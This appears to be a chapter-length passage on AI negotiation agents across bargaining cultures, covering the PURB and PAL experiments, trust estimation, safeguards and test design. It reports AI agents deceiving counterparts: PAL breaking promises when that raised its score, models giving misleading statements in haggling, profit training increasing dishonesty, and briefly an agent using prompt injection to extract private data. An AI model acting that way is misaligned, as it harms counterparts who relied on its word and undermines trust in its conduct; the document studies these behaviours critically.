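About 200 students in Lebanon and the United States each played one game, believing the other player was a person. PURB beat the Americans by 170 points to 146 and lost to the Lebanese by 159 to 180. In the United States, people delivered 65% of what they had promised and PURB delivered 62%. In Lebanon, people delivered 92% and PURB delivered 98%. In one game in each country, a person who needed PURB's help offered two grey chips for three green ones. PURB accepted both offers, but sent all three chips to the Lebanese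 player and none to the American.

PURB lost in Lebanon because its reliability categories were too coarse. It used only three and placed the Lebanese students in the top one, although those who depended on PURB kept 87% of their promises, compared with PURB's 99% in the same games. Because PURB rated the students as trustworthy, it made them generous offers and accepted offers that favoured them.

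The difference between 65% and 92% may exaggerate how different the two groups were at the start. PURB stopped delivering to people it considered unreliable, and someone who receives nothing has a good reason to stop delivering too, so a single early lapse could lower both sides' figures. The students' first proposals are better evidence of the initial difference because the students made them before PURB had done anything. If both sides had kept their word, the Americans' proposals would have given them 149 points and PURB 138, while the Lebanese students' proposals would have given them 125 and PURB 99. Gal and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have offered more because they did not intend to deliver all of it.

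### Winning by breaking promises

Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, replaced most of the hand-written rules with predictions. Their agent, PAL (Personality Adaptive Learning), learned from about 400 earlier games in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. From these it estimated how likely a person was to accept an offer, which chips the person would then send, and whether PAL would eventually reach the goal. It valued its options as follows:

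value of sending certain chips = sum over what the person might send of (probability × value of PAL's best next offer)

value of an offer = sum over acceptance and refusal of (probability × value of PAL's best choice of chips to send afterwards)

PAL looked two rounds ahead, estimated its final score from the position it would then be in, and worked backwards to choose its present move. This calculation gave no value to keeping a promise for its own sake, so PAL kept one only when its predictions implied that doing so would raise its final score.

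Haim and colleagues tested PAL on 157 new students. The table sets its results beside PURB's.

| Agent and country | Agent's score | People's score | Agent's reliability | People's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURB, United States | 170 | 146 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| PURB, Lebanon | 159 | 180 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| PAL, United States | 192.6 | 75.8 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| PAL, Lebanon | 132.6 | 94.9 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
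| PAL, Israel | 152.8 | 97.9 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

(One passage of the 2012 paper swaps PAL's scores for Lebanon and Israel. The scores for the separate types of game confirm the figures given here.)

PAL scored higher than people in all three countries but was less reliable. It was least reliable when keeping a promise would have let the other player reach the goal. When the players needed each other, PAL's reliability on such promises was between 0.05 and 0.14, compared with between 0.25 and 0.45 for people's equivalent promises to PAL.

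In one game in Lebanon, for example, PAL agreed to swap two chips for two and sent both. The next agreement would give PAL the chips it needed to reach the goal. Its data indicated that people in Lebanon usually kept their promises, so it expected the chips to arrive whatever it did, and it sent nothing. The person sent the chips and PAL reached the goal, which ended the game before the person could respond.

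Haim and colleagues count PAL as a success in Lebanon, where PURB had failed, because PAL outscored the people it played against. But a principal hires an agent to gain as much as possible, not to outscore the counterpart, and in Lebanon PAL scored 132.6 points while PURB had scored 159. Averaged over the two countries where both agents played, PAL scored about 163 points and PURB about 165, while people averaged 163 against PURB and 85 against PAL. The comparison is rough because the participants and some details differed between the experiments, but it gives little reason to think that PAL's broken promises raised its own score overall, and they probably greatly reduced its counterparts' scores.

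Both experiments used students, mostly from around Beirut and Boston and from Israeli universities, and students are a poor guide to how purchasing managers behave. Those who played PURB received a fixed payment regardless of their score, so breaking a promise earned them no extra money.

### From a country's average to one seller

PAL began with an expectation about a country and revised it as it played. After each agreement, it updated its estimate of the person's reliability:

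new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × latest reliability

Suppose the buyer's agent used this rule with a seller and started from 0.67, the average in the training data from Lebanon. If the seller then broke three promises completely, the latest reliability would be 0 each time, and the estimate would fall to 0.47, then 0.33, then 0.23. The estimate falls faster when new evidence gets more weight. *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, a companion paper by Haim, Gal and colleagues, used a weight of 0.7. PURB's discount rate of 0.1 would make learning much slower if it worked in the same way.

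| Weight on new evidence | After one broken promise | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Suppose the seller wants a deposit of $10 a unit. The buyer gains $15 a unit if the goods arrive and loses the deposit if they don't. If the agent treats its estimate as the chance of delivery, ordering pays when the estimate is above 10/25, or 0.40. With a weight of 0.3, the agent stops ordering after two failures. With a weight of 0.1, it relies on the group's average for much longer and stops only after five. On orders of 500 units, the three additional failures cost $15,000. A weight of 0.7 is too high, because the agent would drop a good supplier after one accident.

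The right amount of reliance on a group's average depends on how much its members differ. If g is the average and s is the standard deviation of reliability within the group, a standard Bayesian calculation treats the average as worth this many past dealings with the individual:

k = g × (1 − g) / s² − 1

With g at 0.67 and s at 0.3, k is about 1.5, and three broken promises lower the estimate to 0.22, close to PAL's figure. If s were only 0.1, k would be about 21 and the estimate would still be 0.59. Relying heavily on a country's average therefore makes sense only if people there are very similar in reliability. That seems unlikely, because most of the variation in people's values lies within countries.

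Country data had some predictive value. In the companion paper, models trained on one country's games predicted people's choices at least as well as models trained on all three. But average reliability was unstable. Americans averaged 0.29 in PAL's training data and 0.60 when they played PAL. Among Americans who could reach the goal without help, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.69. The Lebanese average was 0.92 against PURB but 0.67 in the training data, which included 64 games against an agent researchers had programmed to be unreliable. Because these figures measure how a group of students treated a particular opponent, it would be a serious mistake for a designer to store them as national traits.

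A low starting estimate can also keep the agent from finding out that the estimate is wrong. If the buyer's agent starts with the American figure of 0.29, which is below the 0.40 it needs to place an order, it doesn't order and gets no evidence. One kept promise would have raised the estimate to 0.50. The agent can therefore exclude honest sellers indefinitely, whereas with an estimate that is too high it would place orders and correct the estimate from the results, at some expense.

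Even an accurate country average penalises a reliable seller for other people's failures, and many countries forbid businesses to give customers worse terms because of their ethnic or national origin. Even without the country field, an agent may use a seller's language, address or name as a substitute. A favourable stereotype can also be harmful. PAL sent nothing in the Lebanese game because it predicted that the person would be honest.

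An agent should start with the same estimate of reliability for every new counterpart, then adjust it using evidence about that counterpart, such as past deliveries or references. If the seller is unknown and the estimate is too low to justify a full order, a small trial order can provide evidence. An order of 50 units would put only $500 of deposit at risk.

### Ways to take advantage of the other side

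PAL exploited people's trust, and an agent could exploit their courtesy too. Some sellers avoid saying a flat no. An agent might correctly read "That may be a little difficult" as a refusal, but pretend to take it as a yes and send the order form. The seller would then have to accept or give the flat refusal it was trying to avoid. An agent could also abuse a seller's patience by prolonging the negotiation. Another round of messages takes the agent almost no effort, but the owner of a family firm has to read and answer each one, and may eventually give up $2 a unit to end the talks.

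Language models have lost to such tactics because training makes them accommodating. In an early phase of its Project Vend, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked another shopkeeping agent into giving away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The employees and journalists were playing, and newer models may resist better, but a customer from a trade where everyone bargains hard could produce the same result without meaning any harm.

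A counterpart can also pretend to hold a norm. The buyer's agent may raise its offer from $85 to $88 per unit if the seller appeals to a different standard of fairness. On 500 units, any seller who claims to believe that larger firms should give more could gain $1,500. If the agent deals with this seller again, it can check whether the seller follows the rule when doing so costs the seller money, for instance when the seller's own customer is the smaller firm. The agent can't check this with a seller it is dealing with for the first time.

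Some tricks target the software directly. In the competition that Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues ran, one agent tried to extract private information from another by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model inside an ordinary message.

A counterpart could also exploit an agent through the choice of language. Since copies of Gemini conceded more as sellers in Korean than in English, a buyer who could use either would have reason to choose Korean. A person would need to be fluent, but another agent could start the same negotiation in ten languages under ten names and continue only with the most favorable reply. The experiment measured the difference between languages but did not test whether buyers could exploit it this way.

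Small, repeated concessions may be the most expensive form of exploitation. An agent that adapts to everybody will do all the yielding when it meets a counterpart that never adapts. If it gives up an extra $1 a unit on a 500-unit order, the principal may not notice, just as the people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not notice their losses. Over 200 such orders, the loss is $100,000. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns more generally that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into outcomes that nobody wanted. A counterpart with a rigid custom can also exploit the agent unintentionally, benefiting for years while believing that both sides are following normal practice.

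### How honest the models are, and how trusting

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured both honesty and credulity. They had copies of the same model bargain over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, for up to six rounds. Each round, the buyer and seller sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price and ran 320 negotiations for each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

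GPT-5.2 then graded the transcripts from 0 to 4 for honesty and credulity. An honesty score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. A credulity score of 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically, and 3 meant tending to trust them. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, whichever model it was, and the other side averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity. In one example, a seller that could go as low as $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

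The models did not visibly gain from misleading each other. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side should take most of the joint gain, but in this experiment it got only 28% to 42%. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed side conceded towards it. If the component sale went the same way, a buyer's agent that knew the seller's $70 minimum would keep between $8 and $13 of the $30 joint gain.

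Relying on that weakness would be unwise. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents further to maximise profit, the agents got better deals and became more dishonest. Training both sides together favoured sellers and reduced the total gain. A provider that rewards its agent for profitable deals could therefore produce one that lies more, even if nobody intended that. The results do not establish how much of the extra profit came from dishonesty.

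The grades also need some caution, because the judge was one of the five models under test and a score near 1 covers much ordinary haggling. In a market where every seller calls the first price fair, perhaps nobody takes the statement as information, and calling it misleading applies the standards of a different market. A false statement about the goods is more serious, because the customs of haggling give the buyer no reason to doubt it.

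Models can mislead about goods without lying outright. *The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a simulated sale of a used pickup truck in which the seller privately knows of defects such as an oil leak. The deception often consists of disclosing facts selectively, playing down a problem or giving an evasive reassurance. The component buyer's agent can protect itself by asking about each important fact separately and treating an evasive answer as no answer. It could also ask the seller to guarantee the fact in the contract, which makes a false answer expensive.

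### How hard a loyal agent may press

One argument for pressing hard is that the buyer's agent works for the buyer and spends the buyer's money, while the seller can refuse any offer or hire its own agent. The buyer's agent may also be unable to judge well who deserves help, since it knows little about either side's finances.

The two sides may be very unequal. A human owner who is tired, courteous and short of time may be facing software that doesn't tire and has data on thousands of similar owners. A popular agent can repeat a ruthless tactic in every negotiation it enters, so it can harm many more people than a single person could. The same developer's model may also represent both the buyer and the seller, in which case a tactic that pleases one of the developer's customers harms the other.

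Anthropic has publicly taken a middle position. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. In its report on Project Swap, Anthropic compared agents with human representatives such as American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client and pass licensing exams. It suggested agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

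*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) and *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. Both took the story from the Financial Times, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment. The company was reportedly also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how it could be suspicious of other agents without becoming paranoid. A person close to the company described another idea, that the user would sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The reports describe ideas under discussion rather than rules Anthropic has adopted.

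The signed document would resemble the buyer's mandate and could settle what the principal wants, but not what the agent owes the seller, who has signed nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether ruthless agents get better results. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from the cheapest model to a stronger one raised the score about six times as much. Some cooperative agents knowingly took books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. In Vaccaro's competition, by contrast, warm and empathetic agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones.

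The two results may be compatible. Warmth is mostly a matter of tone, and a warm agent can still insist on its price, whereas Anthropic's cooperative agents were instructed to care about other people's results. An agent swapping one book also has little to gain by being ruthless. Neither result shows what happens when a ruthless agent negotiates with the same courteous supplier every month.

A useful test is whether a tactic would still work if the counterpart knew about it. Keeping the $100 limit secret passes, because a seller who knows that buyers have secret limits still doesn't know the figure. Waiting for a better price also passes if the buyer really can wait. PAL's tactic fails, because nobody would have sent the last chips knowing that PAL would send nothing. Pretending to misunderstand a polite refusal also fails. The test is less helpful when the counterpart is desperate. A small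 supplier that needs cash by Friday may know exactly what the buyer is doing and still have to accept $71. The principal should decide in advance whether the agent may use such distress, because the choice affects the principal's reputation and conscience more than the agent's calculations.

Access to strong agents also affects how fair hard bargaining is. Colliander reports Vaccaro's view that strong models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, or could widen the gap if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources. A rule that lets agents press as hard as they can is easier to defend if the models help people who could never afford a representative.

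### Safeguards and how well they hold up

An agent can cooperate and still limit what anyone can take from it. When a seller breaks a promise, the agent should risk less on that seller but keep its own promises. If each side responds to a broken promise by breaking one of its own, a single late shipment can start a chain of failures that neither principal wanted.

If a seller wants deposits, each one could be limited to $500 plus whatever the buyer has already gained from that seller. With a deposit of $10 a unit and a gain of $15 a unit, the first order could be for 50 units. If each delivery arrives, the second could be for 125 units, the third for 312, and the fourth for the full 500. A seller that behaved honestly until cheating became profitable, as PAL often did, might keep the third deposit of $3,120. But the buyer would already have gained $2,625 from the first two orders, so its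 net loss would be only $495.

This protection is expensive when the seller is honest. The three smaller orders fall 1,013 units short of full size, which costs the buyer about $15,000 in lost gains if it can't get the parts elsewhere. The agent should therefore use the rule when it would otherwise refuse to deal, or when one loss could seriously hurt the principal.

A concession budget limits what the agent may give away in response to appeals, pressure or requests for one more dollar. In the running example, the budget might allow $3 a unit to accommodate a different idea of fairness and $1 a unit for courtesy, for a maximum of $2,000 on an order of 500 units. Ordinary software should track the concessions, since a counterpart can persuade a model to exceed the budget. A fixed minimum price enforced by software would likewise have blocked the tungsten sales.

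The budget does not detect a feigned norm, and a counterpart that learns the figure will try to take all of it. Small losses can also add up across deals, even though each one is within the limit. The principal therefore needs a second budget for the whole year and a record of which counterparts use up the per-deal budget. If the same seller takes the full $4 on every order, the agent should ask for something in return, such as faster delivery.

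The agent should promise only what its mandate lets it deliver and call an offer final only when it is. Checking the message against the structured offer is unlikely to catch a misleading omission, so the agent also needs an instruction to answer direct questions truthfully or say that it won't answer. For example, it can say "We don't disclose our budget" to protect the $100 limit without lying.

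PURB seemed easy to beat in Lebanon largely because it accepted unfavourable offers and rated everyone too highly. A principal can correct both faults without breaking a promise, which should reassure those who worry that honesty makes an agent easy to beat.

Price limits, budgets and rules about honesty should be the same in every language. Storing the limits and budgets as numbers outside the model prevents a translation from making them sound softer. But an agent with a $100 limit could still settle at $84 in one language and $91 in another. The software can narrow that gap by also setting how much the agent may concede in each round. A seller who switches from English to Korean would then get the same price in a differently worded message.

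## Testing an agent across bargaining norms

The buyer's agent now has a mandate, limits that ordinary software enforces, and rules for tone, fairness and commitment, but these don't prove that it will cope with a seller who opens at $130. A few trial negotiations won't prove it either, because a failure could come from the buyer's customs, the model's habits or the language of the exchange. A test can separate these causes only by varying them independently.

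### Writing norms down as behaviour

Telling a model to play "a Japanese seller" is a poor way to specify a test counterpart. The model will act out whatever its training text associates with the label, and if the buyer's agent then fails, nobody can tell which habit caused the failure. "Opens at $130, hopes for $85 and closes a third of the distance each round" could describe a seller in any country, and anyone can check the transcript to see whether the simulated seller behaved that way.

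| Vague label | Behaviour to specify | Check in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Haggler | Opens 50% above the price it hopes to get | First price divided by target price |
| Indirect | Refuses by making a new offer, never by writing "no" | Share of refusals that contain a plain negative |
| Flexible about promises | May reopen any issue until both sides confirm the whole package | Issues reopened after a yes |
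| Values the relationship | Gives a returning customer a last $1 off | Final concession to returning and new customers |

A tester cannot tell from an agent's behaviour alone what it expects of the other side. One buyer may leave at $130 because it thinks the price is final, and another because it has found a cheaper supplier. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), on norms in groups of language-model agents, argues that researchers have to make expectations observable as well. A tester can do this by asking each agent privately, after every message, what final price it expects and whether it thinks anyone is committed to a deal yet. Being asked may make the agent more careful, so some runs should leave the questions out.

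The tester also has to check that the counterparts follow their specifications, because models sometimes fail to follow even an instruction about which language to use. Sinha and colleagues checked their transcripts with language-identification software and found that models used the required language in about 90% to 98% of cases, depending on the language and game. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated their experiment with Qwen, 12 negotiations meant to be in Korean took place in English. Models probably depart from a bargaining norm more often. The main analysis should keep the runs where this happens, because dropping them would bias the result if agents abandon a norm mainly when talks go badly.

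### Same-norm and mixed pairs

Suppose the test uses two norms. Firm-price agents open near the price they expect and assume that others do the same, while haggling agents open far from it and expect a counteroffer. Each side can follow either norm, so there are four pairings. The invented figures below show the share of negotiations that end in a deal, counting only those where a deal is possible.

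| | Firm-price seller | Haggling seller |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-price buyer | 90% | 45% |
| Haggling buyer | 75% | 85% |

The same-norm pairs agree in 90% and 85% of runs and the mixed pairs in 60% on average, so:

cost of mixing = (90 + 85) / 2 − (45 + 75) / 2 = 87.5 − 60 = 27.5 points

The measured loss from mixing norms would be 30 points if the mixed pairs were compared with only the better same-norm pair, and 25 if they were compared with only the other. Comparing the average of both same-norm pairs with the average of the mixed pairs cancels any effect that a norm has equally with every partner. If firm-price buyers lost another 10 points with both kinds of seller, one same-norm figure and one mixed figure would each fall by 10, and the loss from mixing would still be 27.5 points.

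The two mixed pairs also need separate reporting, because their problems are very different. A firm-price buyer tends to leave when it sees $130, whereas a haggling buyer only annoys some sellers whose stated price was final. The rate is 45% with the firm-price buyer and 75% with the haggling buyer, which are 42.5 and 12.5 points below the same-norm average of 87.5%. A tester who tried only one of these pairs would badly misjudge the harm from mixing norms.

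*PieArena* shows why roles matter even when norms don't differ. When OpenAI's GPT-5 haggled over a property with business students, it took 60.3% of the joint gain on average, but the students always played the seller. GPT-5's share therefore reflects both its skill and any advantage of being the buyer. In a seven-issue job negotiation where students played both roles, the students took 53.8%, and the difference between their share and GPT-5's was not statistically significant. The tester should also alternate who makes the first offer.

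A buyer can't choose the seller's norm, so the 27.5-point difference isn't enough to decide how the buyer's own agent should bargain. Let h be the share of sellers who haggle. A firm-price agent reaches a deal in 90 − 45h percent of negotiations and a haggling agent in 75 + 10h percent. The two rates are equal when h is 15/55, or about 27%, and above that the haggling agent reaches more deals. An agent that recognised each seller's norm and matched it could reach a deal with 90% of firm-price sellers and 85% of hagglers.

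Some runs should let the agents ask questions and restate terms, while others allow only structured offers. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a coordination task, in which some pairs had inherited different norms and some had little opportunity to clear up misunderstandings. Pairs with both problems seldom used either inherited norm, but many improvised a simpler strategy together. Bargaining agents might likewise stop negotiating the delivery date and agree only on price. They would still reach agreement often, but their joint gain would fall from $35 a unit to $30.

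### The language of the instructions and of the exchange

Eom and Khandwekar always changed the language of the instructions and the language of the exchange together. Testing Korean instructions with an English exchange, and the reverse, would show which of the two made sellers concede more in Korean. If it was the instructions, the principal can correct the translation or write every mandate in one language. If it was the exchange, rewording the mandate will probably do little, and the software around the model has to limit how much the agent concedes in each round.

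A thorough test also includes exchanges in which each side writes in its own language, which is possible when both agents can read Korean and English. Eom and Khandwekar propose pairing a Korean-language buyer with an English-language seller, and the reverse, to find out which side causes the shift.

Two norms for each side, two instruction languages and two exchange languages make 16 combinations. With 12 scenarios and three runs of each, the test needs 576 negotiations per model, which is a small job for software. Allowing the buyer and the seller to have instructions in different languages would double the number.

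Few, if any, published experiments pair language-model agents that use different bargaining norms or languages. In the experiments by Eom and Khandwekar and by Sinha and colleagues, both sides always shared a language, though Sinha and colleagues did pair different models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues paired agents that represented different countries, but the agents had to agree on statements of values rather than trade. Qian and colleagues did not have people negotiate with models. How much mixing worsens current agents' results is therefore unknown, and the 27.5 points above only illustrate the calculation.

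### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Deals as a share of cases where a deal was possible, and separately where none was |
| Concessions by role | Distance each side moved from its first offer, as a share of the zone of possible agreement |
| Joint gain | Value created for both sides, as a share of the maximum, counting an impasse as zero |
| Misread commitments | Cases where the two agents, asked privately, disagree about the terms or whether they bind |
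| Breaches of the mandate | Any offer, promise or disclosure outside it, even in a profitable deal |
| Principals' feelings | Questionnaire answers from both principals after reading the outcome and transcript |

Testers can easily forget to include cases in which no deal is possible, such as a seller who needs at least $110 and a buyer who can pay at most $100. An agent trained to please may close every negotiation, and without these cases that looks like excellent performance. *PieArena* screened out models that could not reliably walk away when no deal was possible.

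A formatting error can look like a misread commitment. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final record only 68.3% of the time. The failures often came from explanatory text the model added beside otherwise correct terms. A tester who counted these failures as disagreements would wrongly attribute formatting errors to a clash of norms.

The Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu introduced in 2006, is the usual measure of how principals feel about a negotiation. Its 16 questions cover the outcome, the person's feelings about themselves, the process and the relationship, and one asks whether the person lost face. The inventory was written for people who had negotiated in person, so a principal who has only read a transcript may answer differently. Groups also differ in how they use rating scales, so it is safest to compare the same principal's ratings of same-norm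 and mixed negotiations rather than the average scores of two groups.

A model's ratings are a weak substitute for human ratings. When Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents rate their counterparts, the simulated ratings correlated with human ones at 0.576, which means they account for about a third of the variation in the human ratings. Satisfaction ratings can't replace the financial measures either, since people in Project Deal rated the weaker model's bargains as fair as the stronger model's.

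Principals may also care about things that profit leaves out. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 180 people chose between pairs of negotiations by AI buyers. The researchers then built a score from the buyer's gain, how far the seller came down, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this score reached 0.80 at predicting people's choices, while profit alone reached 0.68. But the researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody. If two groups of principals value a concession differently, a shared score will favour agents that suit the average of the two, so a test across norms should estimate the weights separately for each group.

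### Why prices among completed deals mislead

Imagine 100 attempts in each of two languages, where every deal creates one unit of joint gain.

| | Deals | Seller's share of each deal | Seller's total | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |
| Language B | 80 | 0.30 | 24 | 56 |

If a report covered only completed deals, sellers would appear to lose two-fifths of their share in language B. Across all attempts, including those that ended without a deal, sellers lose one unit in 25 and buyers more than double their gain.

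The average could fall from 0.50 to 0.30 without any particular seller getting a much worse price. Suppose the 50 pairs that agree in language A also agree in B, and the other 30 deals in B give the seller almost nothing. The original 50 deals could still give the seller 0.48 each, because 50 × 0.48 and 80 × 0.30 both equal 24. Nearly all of the fall would then come from adding poor deals to the average. At the other extreme, every seller could be getting 0.30. Running the same scenarios in both languages helps to distinguish these cases, but not always. In Eom and Khandwekar's experiment, only two of the 12 items produced a deal under every combination of conditions.

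The same problem arose in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, with results published in PNAS in 2026. In negotiations over several issues, warm agents earned more points than cold ones overall, but fewer when only completed deals were counted. Warmth helped by preventing impasses, so someone who analyzed only completed deals would have recommended a cold tone.

The remedy is to count an impasse as zero and multiply:

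average gain = agreement rate × average gain per deal

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of possible deals each model closed on its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, and the share of the joint gain the model kept in those deals. GLM-5.1 kept the largest share of the gain, 0.721, but closed only 95.1% of possible deals, so it averaged 0.686 across all possible deals. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 0.699, closed 99.3% and averaged 0.694. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals, 99.9%, but averaged only 0.522.

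### Scenarios, models and planned comparisons

Running the same phone sale 50 times gives a precise estimate of how an agent bargains over that phone, but little evidence of how it bargains over bicycles or flats, whose prices leave more or less room to bargain. The scenario is therefore the independent unit, and extra runs only make the estimate for each scenario more precise.

Eom and Khandwekar followed this rule. They averaged the runs for each item and then tested the 12 averages. Agreement was higher in Korean for 11 items, and for the twelfth, every negotiation in both languages ended in a deal. If language made no difference, all 11 differences would be in the same direction only 0.1% of the time (2 in 2,048). Correcting for the four planned comparisons raises this to 0.4%.

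The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The gap ranged from 0 to 61 points across the 12 items, with a standard deviation of about 18, so the average has a standard error of roughly 18/√12, or 5 points. Using 48 items would halve the standard error. Running the same 12 items more times would reduce only the variation due to chance within each item.

Sinha and colleagues instead treated each run as separate evidence, although they repeated each game with the same stakes. Their small p-values support an effect of language for those stakes and those four models, but they are weaker evidence about bargaining in general.

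A test with six measures and 16 combinations will produce some striking differences by chance. The tester should therefore name a few comparisons in advance, such as how much mixing norms reduces agreement, how much it reduces joint gain, and whether either effect changes with the language of the exchange. In Eom and Khandwekar's data, a seller's urgent need for cash seemed to raise agreement by 16 points more in Korean than in English, with an interval that excluded zero. After correction for four tests, however, the difference could plausibly have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

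The tester also needs to run several models and report results for each. On TERMS-Bench, bargaining style differed much more between models than it did when one model faced different types of counterpart, so an average over models doesn't describe any of them. The counterpart should sometimes run on another developer's model, because two copies of one model may share conventions that hide the misunderstandings the tester is looking for.

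### What the existing tests cover

Parts of four recent instruments are useful for this kind of test. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), the newest of them for conflict, compared simulated disputes with 248 human conversations from KODIS, the basketball-jersey study.

| Instrument | What it measures | Main result | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
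| TERMS-Bench | Price bargaining by 13 models against a programmed counterpart | Most models close nearly all possible deals but differ widely in what they gain | Not covered |
| *PieArena* | Deals, lies, arithmetic, limits and reputation, with models and people | Leading models match or beat trained business students | Not covered |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Value claimed and created, the counterpart's impression, and length of talks | Warm agents do better because they avoid impasses | Entrants' countries only |
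| Kwon and colleagues | Wording, anger and strategy in simulated and human disputes | Models differ from people and usually vary less | Not covered; English only |

The clearest diagnosis comes from TERMS-Bench, in which agents negotiate with a program that has a hidden reservation price, urgency and stance. A language model only puts the program's decisions into words. Every agent faces the same counterparts in the same 1,800 cases, so differences in the results come from the agents. All 13 models earned less when the counterpart's messages contained honest hints about its stance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents giving too much to friendly counterparts and reacting badly to pressure. The leading models' estimates of the counterpart also did not improve over ten rounds. Both results are reasons to doubt that an agent will work out a stranger's customs during the conversation.

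However, the program's rules exclude much of what differs between bargaining norms. Offers may only move towards the other side, so neither side can withdraw a concession. The counterpart leaves only after several rounds, and only over price. The agent's wording, even if insulting, has no effect on the counterpart's decisions.

A tester could rewrite those rules to create firm-price and haggling counterparts. The benchmark already lets users substitute their own price data. In a test with Amazon prices, the ranking of 11 models stayed almost the same (rank correlation of 0.90).

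*PieArena* has the strongest human comparison of the four for ordinary deal-making, with 167 human sessions, but all of them came from one American business school at the end of a negotiation course. Matching these students shows only that an agent can match people who have just learned one way to bargain. Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to take a larger share, and agents with better reputations tended to take a smaller one, so ranking agents by share alone could favor conduct that the buyer's mandate forbids.

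Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the home countries of the 278 people who entered their competition but did not compare bargaining norms. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from an agent whose designer had told it to win by ruthless tactics. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Test scenarios should therefore vary what each side can get elsewhere. The competition's negotiations were all one-off, so they can't show what happens when a supplier remembers last month's tactics.

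The competition could still yield an early estimate of how much agents lose when they bargain with agents that follow different norms. Every agent met every other agent, and the transcripts are public. Researchers could sort the agents by how they opened and how they refused, then compare similar pairs with dissimilar ones. The estimate would be rough because the agents differ in many other ways, but it would cost far less than a new experiment.

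### Simulated counterparts and real people

A model can reproduce a group's average behavior but understate how much its members vary. Suppose real sellers in some trade need five rounds on average to reach their final price, with a standard deviation of three rounds, and simulated sellers also average five, with a standard deviation of half a round. If both follow a normal distribution, an agent that stops after six rounds would pass a test in simulation, where it cuts off about 2% of sellers too early, but would cut off about 37% of real ones.

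Kwon and colleagues gave their models personality profiles and priorities that matched the spread among the human participants, but anger still followed a more uniform course in the simulated disputes than in the human ones. The models also expressed more anger than people did. GPT-4.1 came closest to people in wording and anger, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest in strategy, so no single model was the best substitute for human participants. Claude almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about half of its disputes, compared with about 18% of the human disputes in KODIS.

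*LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, found a similar problem in ordinary bargaining. People adjusted their offers to the situation, while four language models anchored at the extremes of the possible range whatever their bargaining power, and used few strategies. Newer models may vary more, but a tester should measure how much before relying on them.

None of these comparisons involved cultural groups. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) describes a method that bargaining researchers could borrow. The researchers give agents values drawn from a distribution around Hofstede's score for a country, then compare the agents' emotional reactions with those of people in that country. They also run agents with no cultural information to test whether the cultural prompt improves the match.

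If country explains a fifth of the variation in values, the spread within a country is twice the spread between country averages, since √(0.8/0.2) is 2. If country explains only 4.2%, the figure Hofstede acknowledged for individual answers, the spread within a country is almost five times as wide. A simulation with a narrower spread makes people from the same country too alike. Even the correct spread of values would not supply the bargaining norms, which Hofstede did not measure.

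Simulation is enough to check whether an agent stays within its limits, calculates correctly and handles a specified pattern of offers. Human participants are needed when the principal wants to claim that the agent works well with a particular group, when the result depends on offence, trust or loss of face, and before the agent bargains directly with the public. Researchers should recruit people from the relevant trade and ask each person about their norms instead of inferring them from nationality.

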